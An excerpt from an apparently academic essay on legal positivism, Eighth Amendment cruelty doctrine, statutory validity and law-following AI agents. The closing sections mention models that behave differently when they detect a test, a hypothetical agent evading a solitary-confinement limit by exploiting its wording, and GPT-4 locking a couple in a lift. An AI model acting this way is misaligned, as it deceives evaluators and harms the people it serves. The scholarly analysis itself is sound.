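| *Kennedy* (2008) | Death for raping a child | 30 of 36 did not allow it | Banned |
| *Graham* (2010) | Life without parole for crimes under 18 other than homicide | 37 of 50 states allowed it | Banned |

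In *Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008), Louisiana had sentenced a man to death for raping his eight-year-old stepdaughter. Only six states allowed the death penalty for raping a child, and Justice Kennedy thought that, for crimes against individuals, it should be limited to cases in which the victim dies. After the ruling, lawyers noticed that Congress had made the rape of a child a capital crime under military law in 2006, which neither side had mentioned. The court refused to reconsider the case and said that the military statute did not affect its reasoning.

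When the Court decided *Graham v. Florida* (2010), most states allowed life without parole for juveniles who had not committed homicide. The majority relied instead on how rarely judges imposed the sentence, which fewer than 130 prisoners in the country were serving, and on its own judgment that young offenders must have some chance of release. The numbers alone therefore do not explain the rulings, because the justices chose what to count, and in every case after 1989 the count they accepted agreed with their moral judgment.

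Exclusive positivists can easily explain the count of statutes and sentences, because both are social sources. They would explain the judges' independent judgment, which is moral reasoning, as the use of a directed power. Inclusive positivists can treat that judgment as the application of a moral test, but they then have to explain why the opinions of legislatures matter. One explanation is that other people's considered opinions are evidence of what is right and also give unelected judges a reason to be cautious.

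The test also makes it hard to detect a reversal in public opinion. Once the court has banned a punishment, no state can impose it, so the absence of new sentences doesn't show that the public still opposes it. Florida in 2023 and Tennessee in 2024 nevertheless made the rape of a child a capital crime again, hoping that the court would overrule *Kennedy*.

### The turn to history

Russell Bucklew, a murderer on death row in Missouri, asked to be executed with nitrogen gas because tumours in his throat might rupture during a lethal injection. The Supreme Court ruled against him five to four in *Bucklew v. Precythe* (2019). Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the Eighth Amendment was aimed at methods of execution that add terror, pain or disgrace to death. English law had once allowed disembowelling and quartering, but these punishments had fallen out of use by the founding. To win, Bucklew had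 to show that the state had refused, without good reason, a practical method that would significantly reduce a substantial risk of severe pain. Judges can apply most of this test by comparing methods, but they need some moral judgment to decide when a reason is good enough.

In *City of Grants Pass v. Johnson* (2024), homeless people challenged an Oregon city's penalties for sleeping outdoors, which were fines and up to 30 days in jail for repeat offenders. The Court held, six to three, that the Eighth Amendment concerns the kind of punishment a government imposes after a conviction, not what it may make a crime. It reasoned that fines and short jail terms were ordinary punishments, and so neither cruel nor unusual.

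Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in the Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), wrote that the court had stopped using evolving standards of decency, and cited these two cases and four others. One of the others, *Madison v. Alabama* (2019), protects prisoners whose dementia prevents them from understanding why the state wants to execute them. That rule limits who may be punished, not how, so it hardly confirms that the clause covers only methods. Omitting the phrase from six decisions is also weaker evidence that the court has abandoned the standard than overruling *Atkins* or *Roper* would be, and the court has overruled neither.

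Dworkin could also draw on Thomas's account of the original meaning. Thomas wrote that "cruel" originally meant what it usually means now, and quoted an 1828 dictionary that defines it with words such as "savage" and "barbarous". If the meaning has not changed, the dispute is about which punishments are barbarous, and a dictionary cannot settle that. Thomas, like Scalia, relied on founding-era practices to settle it.

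### Hamm v. Smith

In *Hamm*, Alabama asked the Supreme Court to let it execute Joseph Smith, who had beaten a man to death in 1997. Since *Atkins*, states have largely set their own definitions of intellectual disability. Alabama requires an IQ of 70 or below and serious difficulty adapting to everyday life, both appearing before age eighteen. Smith scored between 72 and 78 on five tests, and the margin of error for the lowest score extended down to 69. A federal trial judge called it a close case, considered evidence of Smith's schooling and daily life, and found that he was intellectually disabled.

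The justices took the case to decide how courts should combine several IQ scores. On 21 May 2026 they dismissed it in one sentence without answering, which left the ruling for Smith in place. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in a concurrence that nobody had tested the rival statistical methods in the lower courts, and that even Alabama did not claim any single formula was required. Four justices dissented. Justice Samuel Alito thought the lower courts had misread the scores. Thomas alone called for the court to overrule *Atkins*.

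Fritze (2026), in *Divided Supreme Court decision bars Alabama from executing an inmate*, quotes the law professor Steve Vladeck, who thought Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett were willing to side with Smith but preferred a procedural dismissal to joining Sotomayor. Neither justice gave reasons, so this is a guess, but if he is right, the court currently has no majority for Thomas's view.

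Apart from Thomas, the justices who wrote in *Hamm* argued about margins of error, psychologists' handbooks and Alabama's definition, and hardly discussed whether executing Smith would be cruel. The moral judgment of 2002 has become a rule that lawyers apply with social sources and expert evidence, much as German courts turned good morals into case groups. In 2017 Roberts complained that the court was relying on medical consensus instead of the practice of the states. Medical consensus and state practice are both matters of fact, so exclusive positivists can accept either.

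A month later the court declined to hear the case of Victor Saldaño, a Texas prisoner who also had several IQ scores. Totenberg (2026) reports in *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case* that Texas is likely to execute him, although experts for both sides had concluded that he was not eligible for execution. Declining to hear a case is not a ruling on the merits, so the law that *Atkins* established did not change.

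### How the two disputes cross

Originalists and moral readers disagree about how to read a particular constitution, while positivists disagree about what is possible in any legal system. Taking a side in one debate does not commit someone to a side in the other.

Scalia's reading suits exclusive positivists, because what Americans thought cruel in 1791 is a social fact. But an inclusive positivist can accept it too, and conclude that the Eighth Amendment contains no moral test. An originalist who follows Greenberg and Litman may say that Americans adopted a moral test in 1791 when they banned whatever is in fact cruel. Even Baude and Sachs's argument allows for this. They argue from social facts that the founders' law is still binding, but that law might itself include a moral test.

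A moral reader can likewise be an inclusive or an exclusive positivist, because both can agree that judges must ask what is really cruel. Raz's sources thesis does not require judges to consult history rather than morality when the law does not settle a case.

Although Dworkin was not a positivist, Fortson argues in *Was Justice Antonin Scalia Hercules?* that Dworkin shared the positivists' aim of an objective understanding of law and adopted a modified originalism tied to legal principles. This fairly describes the role Dworkin gave to text and past decisions, but a positivist would not let moral principles determine which reading of those sources is correct.

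The combinations lead to different judgments about the same execution. In April 2003 Oklahoma executed Scott Hain for murders he had taken part in at seventeen. An originalist of Scalia's kind would say the Constitution allowed this then and would still allow it if not for *Roper*. A moral reader who is an exclusive positivist would say the execution was lawful under *Stanford*, however wrong, and that the law changed in 2005. A moral reader who is an inclusive positivist can say it was already unconstitutional, if she thinks a mistaken precedent does not displace the moral test. Someone who takes the clause to refer to current public opinion would need to know whether Americans had turned against such executions by April 2003. Four months later, the Supreme Court of Missouri decided that they had.

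## Whether conduct is unlawful before a court has ruled

When Oklahoma executed Scott Hain in April 2003, a Supreme Court decision allowed the execution. Other prisoners face punishments that no court has considered. If a prison officer crops a thief's ears under a new statute, and a year later the first court to review the statute holds that the punishment is cruel, did the officer break the law?

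An official may inflict a cruel punishment before any court has ruled on it. An inclusive positivist who takes the Eighth Amendment to forbid whatever is in fact cruel will say that the official acted unlawfully, even if he could not have been sure of it at the time. An exclusive positivist will say that he acted unlawfully only so far as existing enactments and rulings had settled the question, and that otherwise he did something wrong that the law did not yet forbid.

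### Void from the start or valid until annulled

Constitutional lawyers disagree about whether an unconstitutional statute is law before a court strikes it down. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), the United States Supreme Court declared that such a statute is not law, arguing that written constitutions would otherwise be absurd attempts to limit a power that nobody can limit. The court applied this view strictly in *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886). County commissioners in Tennessee had issued bonds to pay for railway shares, but the statute that created their board was unconstitutional. The court refused to let a bondholder collect because the board had never legally existed. It wrote that an unconstitutional act "is not a law; it confers no rights" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

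Courts seldom apply this doctrine fully, because doing so would undo years of transactions. Pannam, in *Unconstitutional Statutes and De Facto Officers*, recalls the American scholar Thomas Reed Powell's remark that the law has many devices that "keep it from behaving as badly as it sometimes talks". Under one of these devices, the acts of someone who openly held a public office bind other people even if his appointment was defective.

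German lawyers also regard an unconstitutional statute as void from the start. But an ordinary judge who thinks that an Act of Parliament passed under the Basic Law is unconstitutional may not ignore it and must refer it to the Federal Constitutional Court. If that court declares the Act void, people convicted under it can have their cases reopened. Other final judgments stand but can no longer be enforced.

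Hans Kelsen, who helped draft Austria's 1920 constitution and sat on its Constitutional Court, defended the other model. In *Kelsen on the nature and development of constitutional adjudication*, a translation of a 1929 essay, he distinguished nullity from annullability. A null act never had legal effect, so anyone may ignore it, while an annullable act has legal effect until a competent body removes it.

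Kelsen thought that legal systems generally treat the defective acts of public bodies as annullable, because they let only particular authorities judge those acts. Legal systems treat private acts differently. Germany's civil code, for example, makes an immoral contract void from the start. Kelsen accepted that some supposed public acts are null, such as a "statute" issued by someone with no official position, but he thought legal theory could not provide a general formula for separating null acts from annullable ones.

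In Kelsen's view, a person who treats a statute as null does so "at his own risk". If a court disagrees, it will punish him for disobedience. If it agrees, Kelsen thought, its decision annuls the statute with effect from the day it was enacted, even if the judges say that the statute was void all along. He reasoned that the court might have decided the other way, so nobody could take the nullity as given beforehand. The same argument would imply that a guilty verdict makes someone a thief, because the jury might have acquitted him, and few people would accept that.

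Under Austria's constitution, which follows Kelsen's model, the annulment of a law normally takes effect only for the future, and the court may delay it for up to eighteen months. In December 2020 Austria's Constitutional Court struck down a ban on helping people to end their lives but left it in force until the end of 2021. Someone who helped a dying friend to end their life in the summer of 2021 was still breaking a valid law. When Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a narrower ban in February 2020, it declared the ban void, so an association that had helped someone to die in 2019 had not broken a valid law.

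Inclusive positivists can accept both arrangements and say that Germany has a moral test of validity and Austria does not. Exclusive positivists can explain the Austrian arrangement without difficulty, but they must reinterpret the German doctrine. The easiest way is to follow Kelsen and treat it as annulment with retroactive effect.

### Adams on statutes that bind until a court sets them aside

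The expression "unconstitutional statute" is paradoxical. If the constitution sets the conditions for making a statute, a text that fails them seems not to be a statute at all, and then there is nothing to call unconstitutional. Kelsen later concluded that a constitution must authorise the legislature both to follow these conditions and to depart from them, but that a court may annul a statute if the legislature departed from them. Adams thinks this is too revisionist, because an unconstitutional statute really is contrary to the constitution. But he agrees with Kelsen that such a statute is valid until a court sets it aside.

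His evidence is the effect of such statutes. Until the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, it was unlawful to have an abortion in Texas unless the mother's life was in danger. One could object that nobody had yet established a constitutional right to abortion, so Adams also uses the "heartbeat laws", with which several states banned abortion once doctors could detect a foetal heartbeat. These laws clearly contradicted *Roe*, and their sponsors wanted to provoke a challenge to it. Judges still had to block or overturn them, and many of them became law after the Supreme Court overruled *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022). If they had been void from the start, they would not have needed blocking and could not have come back into force.

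The same example causes some trouble for Adams. If the rulings had ended the statutes' validity, the legislatures would have had to pass them again. Kelsen had noticed that an American court only refuses to apply a statute in the case before it, and that the statute otherwise remains valid.

Georgia's courts also disagreed about the revival. In 2022 a trial judge held that the state's heartbeat law was void because it violated the Constitution, as the U.S. Supreme Court then understood it, when the legislature passed it in 2019. Georgia's Supreme Court reversed the ruling in 2023, reasoning that *Dobbs* stated what the Constitution had always meant, so the law had never violated it. On this view *Roe* was a mistake about the law, which is also how inclusive positivists describe a wrong ruling on cruelty. An exclusive positivist would say that *Roe* was the law in 2019 and *Dobbs* changed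 it.

Adams distinguishes rules that create a power to make law from rules that regulate its use. Alma Diamond, who reviewed his article for Jotwell, illustrates this with an example from her family. Her father announced the week's chores on Sundays, and the children often argued that an assignment was unfair. Nobody doubted that he had made the assignment, because he had spoken on a Sunday. In the same way, a bill that passes both houses of Congress and gets the president's signature is a statute, and a constitutional limit then gives courts a reason to strike it down.

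Adams thinks this holds in every legal system because law comes from human acts. Whether a norm exists depends on whether a legislature has made a decision, not on whether the decision is just. He adds that legal norms also cease to apply only through human acts. So a constitutional provision that unjust statutes are not law should be understood as an instruction to courts to invalidate them.

This does not follow, because even if no norm can exist without a human act, a legal system may require more than the act. Many countries treat a marriage between brother and sister as void, even if the couple went through a proper ceremony. Kinship is not an act of will, and the marriage is void without a court ruling. Adams could answer that kinship is at least an ordinary fact, but that answer would rest on the distinction between facts and moral judgments, which he wants to replace with the distinction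 between form and substance.

### What both camps can reply

Adams argues that inclusive positivists mistake limits on lawmaking for conditions of a law's existence. Waluchow (2009), in *Four Concepts of Validity*, had argued that constitutional limits are validity conditions of a distinct kind. Adams replies that validity is simply the way legal norms exist, and that an unconstitutional statute continues to apply.

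Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of "valid". The legal theorist Giovanni Sartor, for example, distinguishes validity as conformity to evaluative standards, as conformity to lawmaking procedures, and as acceptance by judges and other officials. If Waluchow says that a cruel statute is valid in one of these senses and invalid in another, he and Adams can agree about who has to obey it and what a court ought to do. Waluchow can still hold that the statute's cruelty makes it legally defective before any court rules, which is the point that matters most to inclusive positivists.

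Adams's distinction between form and substance also fits a Canadian case badly. Manitoba's founding statute of 1870 required its legislature to pass laws in English and French, but from 1890 it passed nearly all of them in English only. In 1985 the Supreme Court of Canada held that the English-only laws were invalid but let them operate until the province translated them. Requiring two languages is a condition of form, like requiring votes in two houses, yet officials had enforced the laws for about ninety years. Michael Giudice infers in *Unconstitutionality, Invalidity, and Charter Challenges* (2002) that the laws had been valid all along because officials treated them as valid. If he is right, official practice determines whether a defect makes a law invalid, and officials could in principle treat a moral defect as invalidating too.

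Adams argues, against exclusive positivists, that lawyers do not treat moral limits differently from others. A rule reserving some taxes to the states works the same way as a ban on cruel punishment, since both require courts to invalidate conflicting laws. He also objects that, on the exclusive account, the Eighth Amendment does not forbid even a barbaric punishment until a court has condemned it. Raz replied that people already have a right to go to court and demand that judges use their directed powers. Adams thinks this turns a right not to suffer cruelty into a right to a hearing.

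Giudice, who defends the exclusive account, concedes that it implies some rulings are retroactive. In 1986 British Columbia's appeal court held that the province could not require lawyers to be Canadian citizens. If the court created that rule, it gave a remedy for something that was not fully a legal wrong when it happened. Giudice thinks that retroactive law is objectionable when it punishes someone, but not when it compensates a person whose basic rights the state has infringed.

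Adams holds that the law can use a moral concept without absorbing morality. On his view the ear-cropping statute is valid, but it is also unconstitutional if cropping is cruel, and finding out whether it is cruel may require moral judgment. He applies this view to same-sex marriage in New York, an example the philosopher Liam Murphy had used to contrast theories of law. Murphy thought that on an exclusive view the question was open in 1995 and remained so until the state's highest court decided against same-sex couples in 2006. On a view like Dworkin's, he thought, their exclusion may have been unlawful all along. Adams answers that New York did not allow same-sex marriage in 1995, because its marriage statutes were valid and presupposed a husband and a wife. Whether the judges were right to uphold those statutes in 2006 is a separate question.

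### The hitching post in Alabama

The dispute over statutes concerns norms, but an officer's act is not a norm. The Supreme Court case *Hope v. Pelzer* (2002) tests the theories on such an act. In 1995 Alabama was the only state whose guards handcuffed prisoners to a "hitching post", a horizontal metal bar, if they refused to work or disrupted a work squad. On 11 May that year, guards at Limestone Prison handcuffed Larry Hope to the bar for two hours after he argued with another inmate. They offered him water and a toilet break every fifteen minutes.

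On 7 June Hope dozed on the bus to a worksite, was slow to get off and ended up wrestling with a guard. Four other guards subdued him, put him in leg irons and took him back to prison. According to Hope, he then stood shirtless, handcuffed to the bar, for about seven hours while the sun burned his skin. He got water once or twice and no toilet breaks. One guard gave water to some dogs, then brought the cooler close to Hope and kicked it over.

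Hope sued three guards. The federal appeal court agreed that the punishment was cruel, but held that the guards did not have to pay because no earlier case had "materially similar" facts. It relied on qualified immunity, which protects American officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law that a reasonable person would have known. The Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to three. It held that officials need fair warning that their conduct is unlawful, and that a general rule can give that warning even in a new situation.

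The majority had to assume that Hope's account was true because there had been no trial. Justice Thomas, in dissent, pointed to photographs of Hope wearing a T-shirt while attached to the bar. He also noted that Hope accused only one of the three guards of taking part in the events of June, by attaching him to the bar.

Exclusive positivists can explain most of the ruling from social sources. In 1974 a federal appeals court whose decisions bound Alabama condemned handcuffing prisoners to fences and cells for long periods, and no reasonable guard could have thought that using a metal bar instead made a difference. A 1993 state regulation required guards to offer prisoners water regularly and let a prisoner rejoin his squad when he said he was ready to work. In 1994 the federal Justice Department told Alabama's prison authorities that their use of the bar was unconstitutional, though there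 was no evidence that these guards knew this.

But the majority also wrote that the violation was arguably so obvious that the Court's general decisions on cruel punishment gave enough warning, and that the "obvious cruelty" of the practice should have given the guards some notice. If cruelty can warn a guard that he is breaking the law, the law must already forbid cruel treatment that no court has considered. This supports the inclusive account, but not strongly, because the majority preferred to rest its decision on precedent.

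The court went further in *Taylor v. Riojas* (2020). Texas guards had kept Trent Taylor for six days in two filthy cells, the first covered in human waste, and the appeal court had found no clear precedent about so short a stay. The justices held that any reasonable officer should have realised that the conditions violated the Constitution. An exclusive positivist can reply that earlier rulings already forbade guards to ignore an obvious risk to a prisoner's health, and that recognising sewage as such a risk takes no moral reasoning. The most obvious cases are therefore poor tests, because existing law is most likely to supply the answer in them.

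### Why clearly established law is not the same as law

In damages cases, judges ask separately whether an official violated the Constitution and whether the law on the point was clearly established. The appeals court in Hope's case found that the guards had violated his rights even though the law was not yet clearly established. If a moral clause forbids only what sources have settled, it is hard to see how the guards could have violated it.

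The exclusive positivist's best answer is that the court makes a new rule and applies it to past conduct, while qualified immunity spares the official from paying under a rule that did not exist when he acted. This gives the doctrine a sensible purpose, but inclusive positivists can explain it too, because it is often unfair to make people pay for misjudging uncertain law. The doctrine limits only damages, so a prisoner who asks a court to stop a cruel practice does not have to show that the law was clearly established.

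Since *Hope*, the Supreme Court has usually demanded precedent that puts the question "beyond debate". In 2009 it also allowed judges to grant immunity without deciding whether the official violated the Constitution. One prisoner after another may then lose because no precedent exists, and none of their cases creates one. An inclusive positivist can say that the guards break the law every time but escape liability. An exclusive positivist has to say that the guards have not yet broken the law, to the extent that the sources leave the question open.

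### Legislatures, officials and private persons

When a legislature passes a cruel statute despite a constitutional ban on cruelty, theorists can disagree about whether it has made a legal norm. Inclusive positivists can say that it has not. Exclusive positivists can say that it has, and that the norm stands until a court rules otherwise. Adams can say that the legislature has made the norm but acted unlawfully in doing so. Even so, American courts do not hold legislators liable for their votes.

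Adams argues that unconstitutional statutes bind until a court sets them aside. That argument does not help a guard who leaves a man in the sun for seven hours, because the guard has made no norm for a court to annul. The only question is whether the Eighth Amendment already forbade what he did, and Adams should say that it did if the treatment was cruel. But Adams also writes that constitutional limits impose duties on judges, which leaves the guard's own duty unexplained. Diamond suspects that Adams is too quick to assume that only courts regulate lawmaking, and the same doubt applies to his account of official conduct.

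Unlike the guards in Alabama, the officer who crops ears is following a statute. American law is lenient with such officers. In 1967 the Supreme Court considered police who had arrested clergymen in a segregated bus terminal in Mississippi under a statute that the court had since held unconstitutional as applied to such people. It ruled that the police need not pay damages if they had reasonably believed the statute valid. The ruling excuses the officer without deciding whether he acted lawfully, so both camps can accept it.

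Private persons take the risk that Kelsen described, but its size depends on what they disobey. In April 1963 a court in Birmingham, Alabama, ordered civil rights leaders not to march without the permit that a city ordinance required. They marched anyway on Good Friday. In 1967 the Supreme Court upheld the contempt convictions of Martin Luther King and others because they should have asked a court to lift the order before disobeying it. Two years later it overturned Fred Shuttlesworth's conviction for marching without a permit on the same day, because the ordinance was unconstitutional and he had been free to ignore it.

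Someone who relies on a ruling needs protection if a later court overrules it. Suppose a doctor in Georgia performed an abortion in 2021 that the state's heartbeat law forbade, while a federal injunction prevented the state from enforcing that law. If the law was valid from 2019, as the state's highest court later reasoned, she broke it. A prosecution would still probably fail, because due process entitles defendants to fair warning that their conduct is criminal, and in 2021 every American court had to treat *Roe* as the law.

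## Whether a law-following AI must reason morally, 2022–2026

A prison officer who doubts that an order is lawful has to decide what to do before any court rules on it. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, may soon be in the same position, because several governments plan to give them work that officials now do. Some lawyers want developers to build agents that refuse unlawful orders. If the law bans cruel punishment, such an agent may have to work out what is cruel.

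### The proposal

Cullen O'Keefe, an American lawyer, set out the idea of law-following AI informally in a series of posts in 2022. He described an AI system that would rigorously follow a defined set of human laws as if they applied to it, even if its user wanted it to break them. If unsure whether an action was legal, the system would ask a "Counselor", which could be a human lawyer or another AI system. The Counselor would estimate what an ideal court would decide if everyone knew the relevant facts.

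In *Law-Following AI* (Fordham Law Review, 2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues developed the proposal for agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. A law-following agent would be loyal to the person or body it works for, but only within the law. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". They also want legislatures to impose legal duties directly on agents, and to require agents in the most sensitive government roles to pass a test of law-following before deployment.

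O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about government. Officials often have legal immunity, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to restrain them, and an AI agent lacks an official's fear of prison and disgrace. They list the military, intelligence, policing and prison administration among the fields where law-following agents could make automation safer. They think it matters far more that agents refrain from murder, and follow the Constitution when they act for the state, than that they never jaywalk, so they don't think an agent must obey every law perfectly.

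### Why law and not moral values

Most AI alignment research aims to make systems do what their users or developers intend. A system that does this perfectly will still help a criminal, so some researchers propose value alignment, which adds moral limits that users cannot override. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer legal limits for four reasons. Moral clauses in the law weaken all four reasons, some more than others.

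One reason to draw an AI's limits from law is legitimacy. In early 2024 Google's Gemini image generator produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers of 1943, and critics complained that the company was building its employees' politics into its products. Elected legislatures make statutes, and independent courts review them, so a limit drawn from law has a better claim to people's acceptance than one that a company chose. But Americans ratified the word "cruel" without deciding, for every punishment, whether it was cruel. If an agent has to decide for itself whether a new punishment is cruel, its answer will depend partly on how a company trained it.

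People also agree much more about the sources of law than about the sources of ethics. Hardly any American lawyer denies that the Eighth Amendment is law. On the inclusive reading, however, an agent applying the amendment must go beyond the agreed sources and answer a moral question on which there is no such agreement.

O'Keefe and colleagues add that legal rules are usually clearer than moral maxims, and that legal arguments are easier to assess than moral ones. This is true of a speed limit, but a ban on cruel punishment is hardly clearer than the advice not to be cruel, except where precedent has made it more specific.

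Finally, the law, unlike ethics, has procedures for settling disputes. This reason holds up best when the law contains moral terms, because a court can give a binding ruling on whether a punishment is cruel even if philosophers still disagree. But the court may take years, and a prisoner may serve the whole punishment before it rules. O'Keefe and colleagues also note that some rules that bind the executive are unlikely ever to come before a court.

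### Descriptive and first-order moral reasoning

O'Keefe and colleagues concede in a note that a law-following agent will need, at a minimum, "descriptive ethical reasoning" to understand the content of the law, and they do not say that agents should avoid moral reasoning. An agent reasons descriptively when it works out what some people or courts hold to be right, for example that most American states forbid the execution of children. It engages in first-order moral reasoning when it works out what is right, for example by concluding that such executions are wrong.

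Descriptive reasoning is enough to apply a clause that refers to conventional morality, such as a test of what the local business community considers fair. It is also enough to identify the law if exclusive positivists are right, since the views courts have adopted are social facts. It is not enough if a clause makes validity depend on what is in fact cruel, a possibility the words "at a minimum" leave open.

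Hare and McDowell, who disagreed about thick moral words, would also disagree about whether an agent using only descriptive criteria could recognise cruelty in a new kind of punishment.

### An order for solitary confinement

Suppose a state prison uses an AI agent to assign cells. A prisoner with schizophrenia has assaulted a guard, and the warden tells the agent to schedule ninety days of solitary confinement, which means about 23 hours a day alone in a cell.

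In some places the agent could answer from existing statutes and court decisions. A New York statute in force since 2022 limits solitary confinement to fifteen consecutive days and bars it for prisoners with disabilities, including mental ones. In the same year, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware allowed Angelo Clark, a Delaware prisoner with a serious mental illness, to sue officials over seven months in solitary confinement. The court held that earlier decisions had given the officials fair warning.

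The law is less settled elsewhere. The Supreme Court has never decided whether prolonged solitary confinement of a mentally ill prisoner is cruel in itself. In 1995 a federal trial judge ruled against isolating mentally ill prisoners at California's Pelican Bay prison, but his decision does not bind courts in other states. Suppose the warden's prison is in a state where no statute or binding decision covers holding such a prisoner in solitary confinement for ninety days.

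The agent still has some law to work with. Under Supreme Court decisions of the 1990s, officials violate the Eighth Amendment if they knowingly disregard an excessive risk to a prisoner's health, and the risk must be one that society today does not tolerate. The agent can estimate the risk from the medical file. The sources do not settle whether the danger to guards justifies so great a risk to this prisoner's mind.

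Inclusive positivists who think American officials treat the amendment as a moral test will say the order is already unlawful if the confinement is in fact cruel. The agent then has to reason morally just to identify the law. It must weigh the prisoner's suffering against the guards' safety and consider how far his illness excuses the assault. If it underestimates the cruelty, it will carry out an unlawful order, and if it overestimates it, it will disobey a lawful one.

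Exclusive positivists will say that the agent can identify all the existing law by reading statutes, regulations and decisions. If these leave the question open, the order does not yet violate the law, and an agent that refuses only unlawful orders has no ground to refuse it. Any further reason against the confinement is moral, and the agent will act on it only if its designers have provided for that.

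On Dworkin's view, the agent must find the principles that best justify the decisions as a whole. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that deliberate indifference to prisoners' serious medical needs is cruel, and in 1986 that a state may not execute a prisoner who has become insane. A principle that the state may not use punishment to aggravate an illness would fit both decisions. But the court has also told judges to respect the expertise of prison administrators, which favours the warden. The agent needs moral judgment to decide which principle prevails.

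On the annulment view, which Kelsen and Adams defend for statutes, a regulation that authorises ninety days of solitary confinement remains valid until a court sets it aside. An agent that obeys all valid norms can therefore schedule the confinement without asking whether it is cruel. But Adams accepts that a valid norm can be unconstitutional, and that recognising this may take moral judgment. If the designers told the agent to refuse any order that violates the Constitution, it would have to ask whether the confinement is cruel, as the inclusive positivist's agent does. An instruction to follow the law does not specify whether the agent should obey all valid norms or refuse unconstitutional orders.

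### Acting while the law is unsettled

The agent must decide how to respond to the warden's order even if it concludes that the law gives no answer. An exclusive positivist can accept that this decision requires moral judgment, although identifying the law does not.

O'Keefe and colleagues leave to further research how an AI agent should work out what the law requires. An agent could rely on its own reasoning about the substance of the legal norms, but it might reach very unorthodox conclusions, and acting on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. It could instead predict how a court would rule. It could also consult a human lawyer, though agents that did this for every legal question would be much less useful.

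Whichever method the designers choose, they have to decide how much legal risk an agent may take. Suppose the agent puts the chance that the confinement is unlawful at 30 per cent. A company might reasonably run that risk with a disputed late fee, because it can refund the money, but nobody can undo ninety days of isolation that has worsened a man's psychosis. A threshold that reflects this difference contains a moral judgment about how serious the harms are, even if the agent estimated the probability from legal sources alone.

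Refusal can also be risky, because a prisoner left where he is may attack someone else. The agent could schedule a few days of separation, request a psychiatric assessment and refer the rest to the prison's lawyers. This returns the moral question to people who can answer for their decision, which is probably the best use of an agent in such a case. However, the prison could easily defeat this safeguard by approving every referral without reading it.

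A human officer's moral mistake affects the prisoners he deals with, but if every prison in the country used the same AI agent, one mistaken view of cruelty would affect prisoners in all of them at once.

### Whether following the spirit of the law means following values

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that law alignment cannot avoid the difficulties of value alignment. An agent that follows only the letter of the law may look for the nearest strategy that satisfies the wording but defeats the purpose. If the law limits solitary confinement to fifteen days in a row, the agent might schedule fifteen days, one day out and fifteen more. To avoid this, the agent has to follow the spirit of the law by inferring the purpose behind a rule. She thinks this takes moral or social reasoning, so law alignment "collapses back into value alignment".

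The best reply is that finding out what a rule is for does not require deciding whether its purpose is good. The English judges in the chicken-coop case identified a rule's purpose without judging whether it was good. In the same way, an agent with no view about solitary confinement could recognise that a fifteen-day limit is meant to prevent long isolation, and that letting a prisoner out for one day before returning them does not serve this purpose. New York's legislators foresaw this trick and added a limit of twenty days in any sixty, which an agent can follow without considering the rule's purpose.

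The reply works less well for moral clauses. A ban on cruel punishment is meant to prevent cruelty, so an agent that knows this purpose still has to work out what is cruel. Hernandez Delgado is partly right about these clauses. But the collapse is incomplete, because the agent has to answer one moral question that the Constitution poses rather than decide by its own values what would be best for everyone, and a court can overrule its answer.

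Hernandez Delgado has another objection, which does not depend on moral clauses. Nobody yet knows how to make an advanced agent reliably keep to any standard, legal or moral. Researchers have found that some models behave differently when they detect a test, so an agent might learn to look lawful during an evaluation and break the law afterwards. She calls this performative compliance and recommends monitoring agents after deployment. If she is right, a precise legal rule may be easier to write down than a moral value but no easier to instil in an agent. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current techniques give no strong guarantee of compliance.

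### Staying neutral between Hart, Dworkin and Raz

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) draw on Hart, Dworkin and Raz in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey to which O'Keefe contributed. They deliberately do not choose between the three, because they want broad support for the research. They treat obeying the law as the minimum for good behaviour. The law does not address many moral questions, so an agent that breaks no law may still act badly.

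This neutrality causes few problems when the law is clear, since all three philosophers would expect an agent to refuse to commit fraud. It is harder to maintain in the case of the mentally ill prisoner, where the agent's task depends on the theory. Kolt and colleagues do list the method of interpretation among the choices that designers must make, with textualism, originalism and purposivism as options. An originalist agent might examine how prisons treated the insane in 1791, while a purposivist agent might consider what the ban on cruelty is meant to prevent.

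Kolt and colleagues say that a robustly aligned system would clearly not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. An exclusive positivist would describe such a refusal as a moral decision to disobey valid law, while a natural lawyer might say that there was no law to disobey. The agent does the same thing on either description, but an agent with no standard except the law could refuse only if the natural lawyer were right. Kolt and colleagues recognise that letting agents choose which laws to follow could undermine the rule of law. One solution they mention is to hold agents to international human rights when domestic law violates them. This would give the agent an enacted text to rely on, but human rights treaties also contain moral clauses, including bans on inhuman or degrading treatment.

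### How models judge reasonableness and apply vague rules

Some studies have compared how language models and people apply evaluative words in the law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report on a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, where reasonableness was a major topic. Negligence law asks whether someone took reasonable care, and one study they describe compared how people and models judge whether failing to take a precaution was negligent. Both human jurors and models gave much more weight to how common the precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness, although most scholars think that cost and effectiveness should matter more. In other comparisons, models often matched people but sometimes did not, depending partly on the model.

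These results suggest that models can be good at descriptive moral reasoning. Whether they are good at applying the law depends on what "reasonable" refers to. If it refers to what ordinary people think, a model that copies jurors' emphasis on custom is applying the standard correctly. If it refers to what is in fact reasonable and the scholars are right, the model has learned the jurors' mistake. Some workshop participants had a different reason to doubt that AI systems should be judged against human judgment, which was that these systems should do better than people at many tasks.

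*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) examines how consistently models apply vague principles. It begins with a test in which GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not let a human come to harm. Passengers had mentioned a deadly virus and a government lockdown. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, the model locked them in the lift for their own safety. When told later that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that further confinement might do more harm than good. The model had changed its reading of "harm" under the same rule.

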